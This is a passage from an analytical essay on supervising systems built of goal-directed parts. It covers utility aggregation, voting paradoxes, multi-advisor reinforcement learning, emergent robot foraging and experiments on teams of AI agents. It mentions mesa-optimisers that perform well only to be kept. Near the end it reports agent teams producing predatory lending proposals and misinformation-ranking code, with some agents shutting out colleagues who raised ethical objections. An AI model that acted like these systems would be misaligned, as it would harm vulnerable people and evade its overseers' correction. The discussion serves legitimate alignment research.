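Chin and colleagues observe that an entity can freely reset the goals of its own subsystems but cannot change those of a sub-entity at will. The parcel company can change the thermostat setting in a refrigerated van, but it cannot reset a driver's wish to be home by six, so it has to work around that wish with constraints and incentives. MIRI's advice to aim for a unified system is therefore easier for a designer to follow than for a supervisor that inherits the system's parts. Whether several objectives can be combined into one score is a separate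 question.

### Managed and unmanaged agency

Subsystems can range from a thermostat that anyone can reset to a driver who can resign. A distinction introduced in 2026, between managed and unmanaged agency, treats this difference as a matter of degree. A subprocess has managed agency to the extent that another process, its manager, confines it to a domain, rules out some of the options it could consider, changes it without its agreement, and weakens it when it acts against the manager's goals. It has unmanaged agency to the extent that it can pursue its objective without such limits and resist attempts to impose them.

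Suppose the driving subsystem starts a process to find a way around a boulder on the left, and then a clear path appears on the right. If the process is well managed, it ends at that point. Otherwise it would keep requesting control of the wheels for the left-hand route, and might interfere with whatever was steering right. On this view, much of what people call an instrumental goal, one pursued only as a means to something else, is a closely managed goal.

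A subsystem can be managed in some respects but not others. Engineers can rewrite the heater's formula overnight, but the rover's supervisor cannot take back a slot once the heater has it. In a sudden emergency there is no time to rewrite the formula, so only the supervisor's inability to take back the slot matters.

Management also has drawbacks. Rules that block a few harmful actions usually block many useful ones too, and a subsystem that keeps running into them cannot plan with much confidence. The evidence for this is informal, much of it everyday experience of micromanagement, but Chin and colleagues similarly argue that enforced alignment usually reduces the range of disturbances a subsystem can handle.

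The alternative is to choose subsystems that already prefer to cooperate and then leave them alone. This depends on being able to recognise them, and a mesa-optimiser that performs well only to be kept would be selected too.

### Whether the parts are really agents

Much of this treats parts as small agents, and some readers have objected. MIRI calls its two-subsystem agent "not particularly realistic". In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum version of the same text, Garrabrant says he expects a system to go off in some random direction long before a built-in subsystem gains too much power and pursues exactly what its programmers specified.

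Rohin Shah, another commenter, doubts that subgoals have to be long-term goals. When he writes a post, he tries to make it good without thinking about his wider aims, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence. His subgoal seems to come with limits on time, on the actions he may take, or on how unusual his strategy may be. A subsystem with such limits has much less reason to compete with the rest of the system.

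A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist argues that mismatches between a model's training objective and its real purpose are routine in engineering, and that it is often easy to limit the harm. One of his own models only chooses which items to show a user. He argues that not much could go wrong if a superhuman intelligence replaced it but could still only choose items. David Manheim replies that the mismatch remains whenever designers cannot pass the full objective to the subsystem, however simple the subsystem is. Both can be right, since a narrow output limits the damage without removing the mismatch.

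Human minds give another reason for caution. Someone who wants both to sleep and to keep reading has conflicting goals, but the brain may plan for only one goal at a time. In that case, the goals conflict without separate planners working against each other.

Most of these objections concern how much planning and ambition to attribute to a part, and the two conditions require very little of either. Attributing an objective to a part can also help predict behavior that a plain description of causes and effects might not cover. For the heater, such a description might be a table compiled from the logs, which shows a request for three slots on an evening when the electronics would settle at −10 °C. Suppose the heating element wears, so that each slot adds four degrees instead of five, and the heater can measure this. The table has no entry for a worn element, and a reasonable guess from it would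 be three slots again. Under the utility function, however, three slots now score −100, four score −80 and five score −100, so the heater will request four. At least at first, the heater requests more power as its element weakens.

An engineer could get the same answer by tracing the heater's code, because the code contains the formula. Naming the objective is useful when the code is too long or obscure to trace and the logs don't cover the current conditions. It is also more useful when a subsystem can reach the same result in many ways. Someone who knows that the driving subsystem selects for distance will look for other ways it could travel, such as the wheel cleaning, before relying on a ban on drive-start. Naming the objective adds almost nothing for nostalgebraist's model, which can only choose items from a list. If a subgoal has limits of the kind Shah describes, the statement of the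 objective should include them, because without them a reader would predict that a writer never finishes a post.

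## Whether several utility functions can be combined into one

If each subsystem's objective can be written as a utility function, a simple supervisor could collect each subsystem's score for every plan, add up the scores, and carry out the plan with the highest total. The subsystems would keep their separate objectives, but the supervisor's only objective would be to maximize the total, so it would not need to settle disputes case by case.

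### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* summarises his theorem as follows. If several parties agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed, weighted sum of their utilities. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off.

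Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a geometric argument for two parties. Each policy is a point on a chart, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A supervisor can also choose between two policies at random, which makes every point on the line between them available, so the points fill a shape with no dents. The Pareto optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. For any point on that edge, there is a straight line through it that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights for combining the two utility functions.

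Harsanyi's own version concerns the preferences of a group. It assumes that the group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

The assumption about indifference suits a supervisor that exists only to serve its subsystems, but the rover's supervisor has a mission of its own. Suppose two routes cover the same distance, allow the same number of measurements and keep the electronics equally warm, but only one of them climbs the ridge. Every subsystem scores the two routes equally, so any weighted sum of the scores is also the same for both. A supervisor that maximised the sum would have no reason to choose the ridge.

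The theorem does not determine the weights, and the choice of plan can depend entirely on them. This limits how far a designer can rely on the total as a guide, even though a rover that drives far, measures a lot and stays warm is probably doing something useful.

### The scale of the scores

Suppose the rover has two plans for the day, and the subsystems score them like this:

| | Driving | Instrument | Heater | Total |
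|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Plan B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Plan A, driving scores × 10 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 104 |
| Plan B, driving scores × 10 | 60 | 9 | 3 | 72 |

Suppose the driving subsystem scores plan A at 10 and plan B at 6, and the other scores total 4 for plan A and 12 for plan B. Plan B wins by 18 to 14. If an engineer multiplies all the driving scores by ten, plan A wins by 104 to 72, and any factor above two is enough to change the winner. The driving subsystem still behaves exactly as before, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents only which gambles an agent prefers, and multiplying every score by ten doesn't change those preferences. Nothing in the subsystem's behaviour shows which factor is right, so giving all the subsystems "equal weight" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

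A natural remedy is to rescale each subsystem's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 1, but then adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which of the other plans wins. With only plans A and B, plan A wins by 2 to 1, since both driving and the heater prefer it. Suppose the engineers add a plan C, in which the rover switches everything off and every subsystem scores 0. Plan A still gets 1 from driving, 0 from the instrument and 1 from the heater, but plan B now gets 0.6, 1 and 0.75, and wins by 2.35 to 2.

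### Voting and the ideal arbitrator

Rankings have no units, so the supervisor could ignore the scores and let the subsystems vote. Suppose it has to choose between working on the ridge, in the valley or at the camp. The driving subsystem ranks them ridge, valley, camp. The instrument ranks them valley, camp, ridge, and the heater ranks them camp, ridge, valley. The ridge beats the valley, the valley beats the camp, and the camp beats the ridge, each by two votes to one. Whichever site the supervisor chooses, two of the three subsystems rank the same other site higher.

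Each subsystem's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the supervisor holds the votes in sequence, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, their order decides the outcome. Starting with ridge against valley leads to the camp, while starting with valley against camp leads to the ridge.

Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty extends beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, he required a rule to handle any coherent set of individual preferences and to order the alternatives without cycles. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, and it must not let any one person's strict preferences always prevail. The group's ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how its members rank those two. No rule meets all these conditions when there are at least three alternatives.

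*On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) applies this result to an agent made of learning modules. Each module learns from its own rewards, and an arbitrator combines the modules' preferences to choose one action for the agent. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) restates the argument in terms of an ideal arbitrator, which would work with any set of modules, respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and have no dictator among the modules. Rescaling one module's values would also leave its choice unchanged. No arbitrator can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more actions.

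How much the result matters depends on which of these conditions a supervisor needs. The engineers know which three modules the rover has, so its arbitrator doesn't have to work for every conceivable set. Majority voting among three subsystems produces no cycles if the options lie along a line and each subsystem ranks options lower the further they are from its top-ranked point. In the example, the heater doesn't fit this pattern if the options are ordered ridge, valley, camp, because it ranks both the ridge and the camp above the valley.

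If the rescaling condition covers only multiplication, a supervisor could satisfy it by multiplying the subsystems' scores together instead of adding them. Plan A then gets 10 × 0 × 4 = 0 and plan B gets 6 × 9 × 3 = 162, and B stays ahead if the driving scores are multiplied by ten. But adding ten to both of the instrument's scores, which also leaves its preferences unchanged, puts A ahead by 400 to 342. Multiplying the scores together needs no common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero. It also fails if scores can be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

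Bhat and colleagues give up the ban on dictators and propose a "benevolent dictator", a special module that chooses the action. This seems the right condition for a supervisor to drop. Arrow was concerned with societies, where a dictator overrides people whose preferences ought to count. The objective of the rover's heater doesn't need to count in the same way, and the engineers built the supervisor to put the mission first.

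Simpkins and Isbell turn this proposal into an algorithm called Arbi-Q. The arbitrator has its own reward and learns which module should choose the action in each state. They tested it on a grid where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf, with one module for each task. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, a method that adds the modules' values settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's performance did not fall.

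The comparison gave Arbi-Q one advantage, because its arbitrator learned from the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge the results, while the additive method had no access to that score. The experiment still shows that an arbitrator with its own reward can work with modules that have mismatched units. But because the selected module takes its preferred action, Arbi-Q can never choose a compromise that is every module's second choice.

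### Adding up estimates of the future

Even when the subsystems' utilities are in common units, a supervisor can add the wrong numbers. A plan's value usually depends on what happens after the next action, so each subsystem has to estimate the value of later events too. In reinforcement learning, this estimate is a Q-value, the total reward a learner expects if it takes a given action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Learners usually discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.9 for each step of delay.

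Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study an arbitrator that adds the Q-values from several subagents, each with its own reward function, and takes the action with the highest sum. The whole agent reaches the best policy for the summed rewards if the subagents all learn with the Sarsa algorithm, but generally not if they use Q-learning.

Sarsa and Q-learning make different assumptions about who will choose later actions. Sarsa bases each subagent's estimates on the policy the whole agent is following. Q-learning assumes that the action best for that subagent will be taken at every later step. Each subagent's Q-learning estimates would be correct if it controlled the whole agent, but the subagents cannot all have that control.

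Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can paralyse a system. In a version of their example adapted to the rover, it can go to the ridge, which is worth 10 to the driving subsystem, go to a rock, which is worth 9 to the instrument subsystem, or wait. Reaching either place ends the run. The driving subsystem assumes that the rover will go to the ridge after waiting one step, so it values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The instrument subsystem assumes that the rover will go to the rock, so it values waiting at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting therefore totals 17.1, against 10 for the ridge and 9 for the rock. The supervisor waits at every step, because the totals stay the same.

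Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Breaking ties at random would not help, because the rover's options aren't equally good. The problem is that the sum adds the values of each subsystem's best future, even though those futures are incompatible. If the subsystems instead calculated their values assuming that the rover would go to the ridge next, waiting would score 9 for driving and 0 for the instrument, and the ridge would win by 10 to 9.

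They also tested the effect in a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two roaming ghosts, using a separate advisor for each possible piece of fruit. When each advisor planned as if it would be in charge later, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the advisors predicted the joint policy instead, the player collected the fruit almost optimally. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also kept the player from getting stuck, but the advisors had trouble detecting distant fruit when the rewards were noisy.

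Laroche and colleagues prove that this repair, predicting the joint policy, leads to the best overall policy if every advisor can observe the full state, but they have no guarantee when each observes only its own part. The rover's heater would need to know where the rover was likely to drive, which it can't work out from the temperature. No attractor can occur if advancing one task sets the others back by no more than the lost turn, as can happen in scheduling. The rover may not meet this condition, because driving towards the ridge may take the instrument further from its rock.

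### Subsystems with different expectations

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all parties use the same probabilities. Critch shows that if their beliefs differ, maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is not, in general, Pareto optimal.

Suppose the rover will have one spare slot tomorrow. Driving and the heater each score 1 if they get it and 0 if they don't. Driving's forecast gives a 90% chance of a mild morning, and the heater's gives 30%. A supervisor that weights them equally has no reason to favour either, so it might toss a coin, which gives each an expected score of 0.5. If the slot instead goes to driving on a mild morning and to the heater on a cold one, each has a higher expected score by its own forecast, 0.9 for driving and 0.7 for the heater. Unequal fixed weights would not produce this arrangement either, because they would give the slot to the same subsystem in any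 weather.

Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs. It must also shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed, as if the parties had bet influence over the machine on their predictions. If a rover's driving and heater subsystems start with equal weights, a mild morning makes driving's weight three times the heater's, because driving gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the heater gave it 0.3. A cold morning makes the heater's weight seven times driving's.

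This result is less of a problem for a supervisor than it may seem. There is only one slot, so the subsystems can both expect to do better than with the coin only because their forecasts disagree. Critch considers parties such as two countries, which will build a shared machine only if both accept its policy. A supervisor can set its policy without agreement from driving or the heater. If it has a good forecast, it can use that forecast to evaluate every subsystem's utility, which restores Harsanyi's assumption. Letting priority follow accuracy could even harm the mission, because a subsystem with better sensors would gain influence even if its task were unimportant.

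### Groups without a single utility function

The researcher John Wentworth once argued that a group of subagents may have no utility function, even if each member has one. His example is a committee choosing a pizza, where any member can veto a change. In a later version, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. The committee will switch from mushroom to pepperoni, because both members prefer pepperoni, but it will not switch to or from anchovy.

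No single utility function can represent these vetoes as indifference, because anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete.

The rover's rule that a subsystem keeps its slots until its task ends has much the same effect. Whether driving or the heater got six slots this morning, it keeps them. Someone looking for one score over all allocations would find that the rover sometimes keeps the first allocation instead of switching to the second, and sometimes does the reverse.

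Wentworth changed his mind four years later in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. They argue that the committee can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to block a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to block one from anchovy to pepperoni. The promises take effect at random, with the probabilities set so that the committee ends up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. If members keep making such contracts, the group should come to act as if it had a single utility function.

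The argument works only if the members can make binding contracts. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that members who expect different offers might not find probabilities they both like, although bets or insurance might help. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument considers only a short-sighted veto rule, under which the group rejects any exchange for something that some member likes less than the current option. A group that looked ahead might accept anchovy because it knew an offer of pepperoni was coming, without having a general preference between the two.

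Completing the preferences would not resolve much for the rover anyway. If the subsystems used contracts to form a single utility function, it would combine their own objectives, none of which refers to the ridge.

### When pooling benefits every member

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) study whether every subsystem gains from such a combination. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. An agent benefits from joining a group if its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

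Lee and colleagues compare two ways of combining distributions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to one. Logarithmic pooling is equivalent to adding the weighted utilities, so it is close to Harsanyi's sum. They prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are only two outcomes, but with three or more it can make every member better off.

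When two members disagree about the probabilities of two outcomes, the pooled probability lies between theirs. If both favour the same outcome, the pool moves one of them towards that outcome and the other away from it. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

With a third outcome, the two subsystems can share a favourite. Suppose driving and the instrument each give a probability of 0.90 to stopping on the ridge. Driving gives 0.08 to continuing past it and 0.02 to stopping early at some rocks, and the instrument has these two figures reversed. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives the ridge about 0.92 and each of the others about 0.04. Each subsystem's average utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool lowers the probability of the outcomes on which they disagree and raises that of their shared favourite. A linear pool would leave the ridge at 0.90 and lower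 both averages to about −0.417.

Lee and colleagues prove that, even with logarithmic pooling, in some groups no choice of positive weights benefits every member. They also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so a supervisor that satisfies a subsystem may not have satisfied the parts inside it.

Lee and colleagues' framework has no scale problem, because it treats the scale of an agent's utilities as part of what defines the agent. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would make the agent's probability distribution much sharper, and so make it a different agent. This makes sense for a language model, which is trained to give high probability to the text it sees. It is harder to justify for the heater, whose formula involves temperature and power but no probabilities. Lee and colleagues also caution that the components in their theory need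 not correspond to identifiable parts of a trained network.

### Fixing a common scale

A designer can address the scale problem simply by choosing the units, as engineers routinely do. *Combining Multiple Goals in a Behavior-Based Architecture* describes a robot design in which each subsystem votes for and against possible commands, and a central arbiter chooses the action that best satisfies the current goals. Its developers have used the design to combine independently developed subsystems. Such a scheme works only if a strong vote means roughly the same thing whichever subsystem casts it, and the designer can make sure that it does.

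This reply is sound for a rover whose parts all come from one team. To choose between plans A and B, the designer only needs to know whether the mission calls for multiplying the driving scores by more or less than two, with the instrument and heater scores unchanged. But other pairs of plans have other thresholds, so a supervisor that faces many plans needs a fairly precise conversion rate.

The rate may also change during the day. A kilometre of driving is worth a lot to the mission before the rover reaches the ridge and perhaps nothing afterwards. An extra degree of warmth matters little at noon but might save the electronics at night. The designer therefore has to know what each subsystem's success is worth to the mission in every situation the rover might meet. Using Arbi-Q requires the same knowledge, because someone has to write the arbitrator's reward. No weighting of the three scores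 can rank a drive to the ridge above an equally long drive on the plain, so the designer also has to add a term for the ridge.

A designer who knows all this may still be unable to express it as a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out the exact conditions under which one number per step, based only on the current situation, can express a task with several objectives. For example, a designer might want to keep the lowest of the three subsystems' running totals as high as possible. The best next action would then depend on which subsystem had fallen behind, which the rover's current position and temperature might not show.

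Choosing the units is harder still when the designer does not know what a subsystem's score measures. In the learned driving module that counted wheel turns, a weight meant for distance would also reward spinning the wheels in the sand. The parcel company also has to rely on what a driver says or does to learn how much he minds a late shift. A driver who knows the company adds up everyone's scores can multiply his own by ten, so the company would need something like a payment scheme that makes honest answers worthwhile.

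## Functions that arise from interaction and that no part contains

A supervisor that adds up its subsystems' scores misses anything that no subsystem scores. Some useful functions appear in none of the scores because they come from how the subsystems affect one another. Ants, for example, lay a path to food by dropping scent and following it, and no ant has a plan of the path.

In *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*, the AI researcher Luc Steels uses the term "emergent functionality" for a function that nobody explicitly builds in. It arises as a side effect of the system's internal dynamics or of its interaction with its surroundings. In Buckminster Fuller's geodesic domes, opposing stresses balance each other, and the dome can carry weight only once the builder adds the last component. A brick wall, by contrast, gets its strength from the rigidity of its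 bricks. As an example of interaction with surroundings, Steels mentions worms that cannot move on their own. In water of the right density, their skin starts to contract and stretch, which pushes them forward.

### Emergence and its relatives

*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes between two properties that many writers treat as the same. A system shows emergence when its parts interact to produce coherent behaviour of the whole that is new relative to those parts. It organises itself when it acquires and maintains structure without outside control. Either can occur alone. The volume of a gas emerges from the attraction and repulsion between its particles, but a gas in a steady state isn't becoming more ordered. A team of software agents may organise itself while every agent holds a model of what the team should achieve. The team's behaviour is not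 emergent in that case, because it is already present in the parts.

Under these definitions, a supervisor that gives orders from outside ends self-organisation but may leave an emergent function intact. Emergent behaviour also need not be useful, since a traffic jam emerges from the way cars interact but doesn't help the drivers.

The philosopher Mark Bedau uses "weak emergence" for behaviour that follows from the parts' rules but that people can discover only by simulating the system step by step. Steels's term, emergent functionality, concerns where a function comes from, regardless of how people can discover it. A dome's strength is emergent in Steels's sense but not in Bedau's, because an engineer can calculate it before anyone builds the dome.

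A design surprise is different again, because it depends on what the designers happened to know. A dome's strength comes from the interaction of its parts, however many domes engineers have built. *On the Design of Complex Emergent Systems* (Valckenaers, Van Brussel and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of Europe's railways. Each country built a network for its own needs and chose details, such as the exact track width, that its transport problem did not dictate. When the countries joined their networks, passengers and goods had to change trains at almost every border. Valckenaers and colleagues call such results emergent because no designer planned them, but anyone who compared two track widths could have predicted this one.

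### Robots that collect rocks

Steels develops his idea through an imagined mission to a distant planet. A vehicle has to bring back samples of a certain rock, which lie in clusters at unknown places. Signals from Earth arrive late and sometimes not at all, so a group of small robots must find the samples and carry them to the vehicle on their own. Steels rejects a design in which each robot builds a logical description of the world, plans from it and negotiates with the others, because it would need too much computing power on every robot and vision programs that did not exist at the time.

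Instead, he gives the robots a few simple rules, which he adds in stages. He tests them in simulations with 100 samples and between 8 and 256 robots. In the first stage, a robot moves in random directions and turns away from obstacles. It picks up a sample if it senses one and is not carrying one, and drops it when it senses the vehicle. These rules eventually work because a random walk in a bounded area will reach every point. Extra robots shorten the search for samples but not the journey back, since each loaded robot still has to find the vehicle alone and by chance.

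In the next stage, the vehicle emits a sound that fades with distance. An exploring robot moves toward weaker sound. When it senses no weaker spot, or picks up a sample, it follows the sound back to the vehicle. Loaded robots now take a direct route, but a robot that finds a rich cluster still cannot guide the others to it.

In Steels's solution, a robot carrying a sample drops two crumbs as it goes, and a robot without a sample moves towards the highest concentration of crumbs it senses and picks up one crumb where it finds any. With these rules, 8 robots finish in about 2,500 time steps, compared with 30,000 in the earlier experiments, and 256 robots finish in slightly under 1,000. Most of the remaining wasted time comes before a robot finds the first sample. In one run with 16 robots, nearly every search from about the seventeenth sample on took only as long as the walk from the vehicle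 to the cluster.

Each robot follows rules for reacting to crumbs, and none of these rules directs the group to build a route. Robots that follow crumbs are more likely to reach samples, and they add more crumbs on the way back, so the trail grows stronger. When the samples run out, the robots only remove crumbs, and the trail disappears. Even the direction of travel is a side effect. Robots follow the trail towards the rocks because more crumbs lie there on average. A robot's internal state records only whether it is exploring or returning, so no robot represents the trail or the collective foraging that depends on it.

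### What a supervisor could change

Suppose a supervisor on the vehicle wants more samples from the north. Sending one robot north achieves little because it will soon go back to following sound and crumbs. The group can lose any single robot without much harm, and for the same reason it barely responds to an order given to just one.

The supervisor can do better by changing the robots' surroundings. It can make the sound louder, which lets the robots wander further from the vehicle. It can drive the vehicle north, and the robots will follow the sound. It could also lay a few crumbs of its own.

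Changing a rule for every robot would have a larger effect, but it would be harder to predict. At any spot on the trail, each loaded robot that passes adds two crumbs and each empty robot removes one, so the pile grows when more than a third of the passing robots are loaded. In one of Steels's runs, the trail shrank considerably for a while because more robots walked out empty than returned with samples.

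If loaded robots dropped only one crumb, the pile would grow only when more than half of the passing robots were loaded. But most robots that return loaded along the trail also walked out along it empty, so the loaded share would rarely exceed half. The trail would hardly form, and the group would lose most of the benefit of cooperating. Steels did not test this change, and the calculation leaves out robots that miss crumbs or take other routes. Still, it suggests that a small change to one rule could remove a function that is not stated in that rule.

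If the supervisor ordered empty robots to leave the crumbs in place, the trail would form faster, and the order would look like an improvement while the samples lasted. Once they ran out, the trail would never fade and would keep drawing robots to the exhausted site.

### The control problem

The supervisor's difficulty can take the form of a short argument:

1. A supervisor's commands address parts.
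2. An emergent function belongs to the interaction of the parts with one another and with their surroundings.
3. The effect of a command on the function therefore depends on a map from the behaviour of the parts to the behaviour of the whole.
4. The supervisor may not have this map.

If all this is true, every part could obey the supervisor perfectly and the supervisor would still not know what to order.

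The opening premise is slightly too strong, since a supervisor can also act on the surroundings, as the vehicle does with its sound. This doesn't help much by itself, because the supervisor still has to know how a louder sound will affect the foraging.

De Wolf and Holvoet hold that the parts of an emergent system are controllable while the whole is "not directly controllable". In their view, central control would require some part to have a representation of the global behaviour, such as a plan. They add that the collective behaviour is still implicit in the behaviour of the parts, provided the parts are studied in context and not in isolation. A mapping from the parts' behaviour to the collective behaviour therefore exists, but a supervisor may not be able to obtain it in practice.

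Ramadge and Wonham's theory assumes that it can, since the joint automaton of all the parts contains the map. For the robots, such a model would be enormous. If each robot could be in any of 100 places, either loaded or empty, ten robots would have 200¹⁰ joint states, or about 10²³, without counting the crumbs. The designer would also have to know where the rocks were, and the robots are there to find them.

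Subsystems with their own objectives make the map harder to obtain because they may respond to the command itself, as the rover's driving subsystem did when it lengthened its drives. A supervisor also can't assume that giving the parts better options will improve the result. Braess's paradox shows this for roads, where a new link can slow every driver down.

### Measuring and steering the whole

A thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking individual air molecules, and a supervisor could treat an emergent function the same way. The vehicle could count the samples that arrive each hour, try three crumbs instead of two, and keep whichever number brings in more samples. It would learn how the few changes it can make affect the total, though it would never have the full map.

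Organic Computing, the study of computer systems made of many self-organising parts, proposes this approach and calls it controlled emergence. In its observer/controller architecture, one component measures the collective behaviour and another intervenes when that behaviour leaves the desired range. Work on small examples suggests that users can set a goal for a collective quantity, such as the number of clusters in a distributed system, even when the system is too nonlinear to analyse mathematically.

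*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies this kind of measurement to groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many they are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all react to "too high" by lowering their guesses by five, the total falls by fifty and may overshoot the target, so the group needs members who react differently from one another.

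Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Whether two tossed coins match is information of this kind, because seeing only one coin gives no clue. One of his tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. The test can miss synergy, because it subtracts information that several agents share once for each of them.

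In the main experiments, with groups of ten, Riedl found signs of synergy even under plain instructions, but the agents' contributions were poorly aligned with the goal. Giving each agent a persona created stable differences between them, but they complemented each other in pursuing the target only when he also told them to think about what the others might do. This supports the reply to the control problem, because Riedl changed a collective pattern through instructions to the parts and learned the effect by experiment. But the groups given plain instructions show that synergy is different from useful coordination, so a supervisor that simply maximised synergy could be optimising the wrong measure. Riedl does not claim that the groups do better than a single agent.

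The method works best when the function responds gradually to changes. A geodesic dome carries no load until its last component is in place, so a supervisor that made small changes and watched the load would find no trend to follow. The system must also be able to survive the errors made during learning by trial, and the rover might freeze on the first bad night. Even when both conditions are met, a measurement that leaves something out can mislead a supervisor. For example, a supervisor that measured samples per hour would have favoured the rule that leaves crumbs on the ground.

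### Teams of AI agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by researchers at Anthropic, the MATS programme and the Constellation Institute. The experiments compare single agents with "AI organisations", in which agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. In the main experiments, every agent in a team runs on the same model as the single agent.

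In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy answers a client's request for a business proposal. Its agents work as managers, specialists and interns, and communicate by email. Each task is based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants more profit from lending, and its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities. AI graders score each proposal's business value. They also score its ethics, using a rubric adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

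In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coding agents, and the researchers run the resulting program on new data. One program recommends news articles, and false stories attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the teams scored higher on average on business goals and lower on ethics. In the lending task, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to a summary by Shen and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a programme for customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them automatic refinancing, with paperwork to satisfy regulators.

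Refusals account for only about 22% of the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks. Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had produced them. The ratings averaged 0.72 for proposals from single agents and 0.38 for those from teams, although only one person rated each proposal.

The gap varied with the model. The table gives the teams' average ethics score minus that of single agents, as Shen and colleagues estimate it for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5:

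| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings. In the news task, it made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change. This is an example of the missing map, since the same improvement to every part affected the whole differently depending on the task.

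The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, a Google DeepMind preprint suggests that a team of agents often performs worse than one agent working alone.

### Emergence or division of labour

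Dividing the work could explain much of the result. When a manager splits a task, any constraint left out of the sub-tasks tends to disappear. In one run of the news task, the team's documentation stated the goal of minimising misinformation, but another agent's code ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. False stories made up 88% of its top 50 recommendations, against 20% for the single agent. A lone programmer could make the same mistake, but would be more likely to notice that the code contradicted the documentation. This failure requires no interaction beyond dividing the work and combining the results.

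Other observations look more like emergence. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns, and others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. This made the agent that wrote the final proposal less likely to hear the objections. In effect, the team filtered out dissent, although in the ordinary runs nobody had told the agents to ignore ethics. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out that the two conflicted.

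Shen and colleagues did not test a team with the same roles and sub-tasks but no communication between the agents, which they would need to separate the two explanations. They varied the structure, size and connections of 90 consultancy teams and found that these made little difference to the gap. This somewhat favours division of labour, since a gap produced mainly by interaction would probably depend more on who could write to whom. But the agents in all of these teams could communicate, so the study does not establish emergence or rule it out.

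What a supervisor should do depends on how the constraint is lost. If it disappears when the manager divides the work, the supervisor can write it into every sub-task. If the agents exclude any agent that raises it, the supervisor also has to monitor which agents receive whose messages, because an agent with the right instructions may have no influence on the result.

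## Competing claims on shared resources

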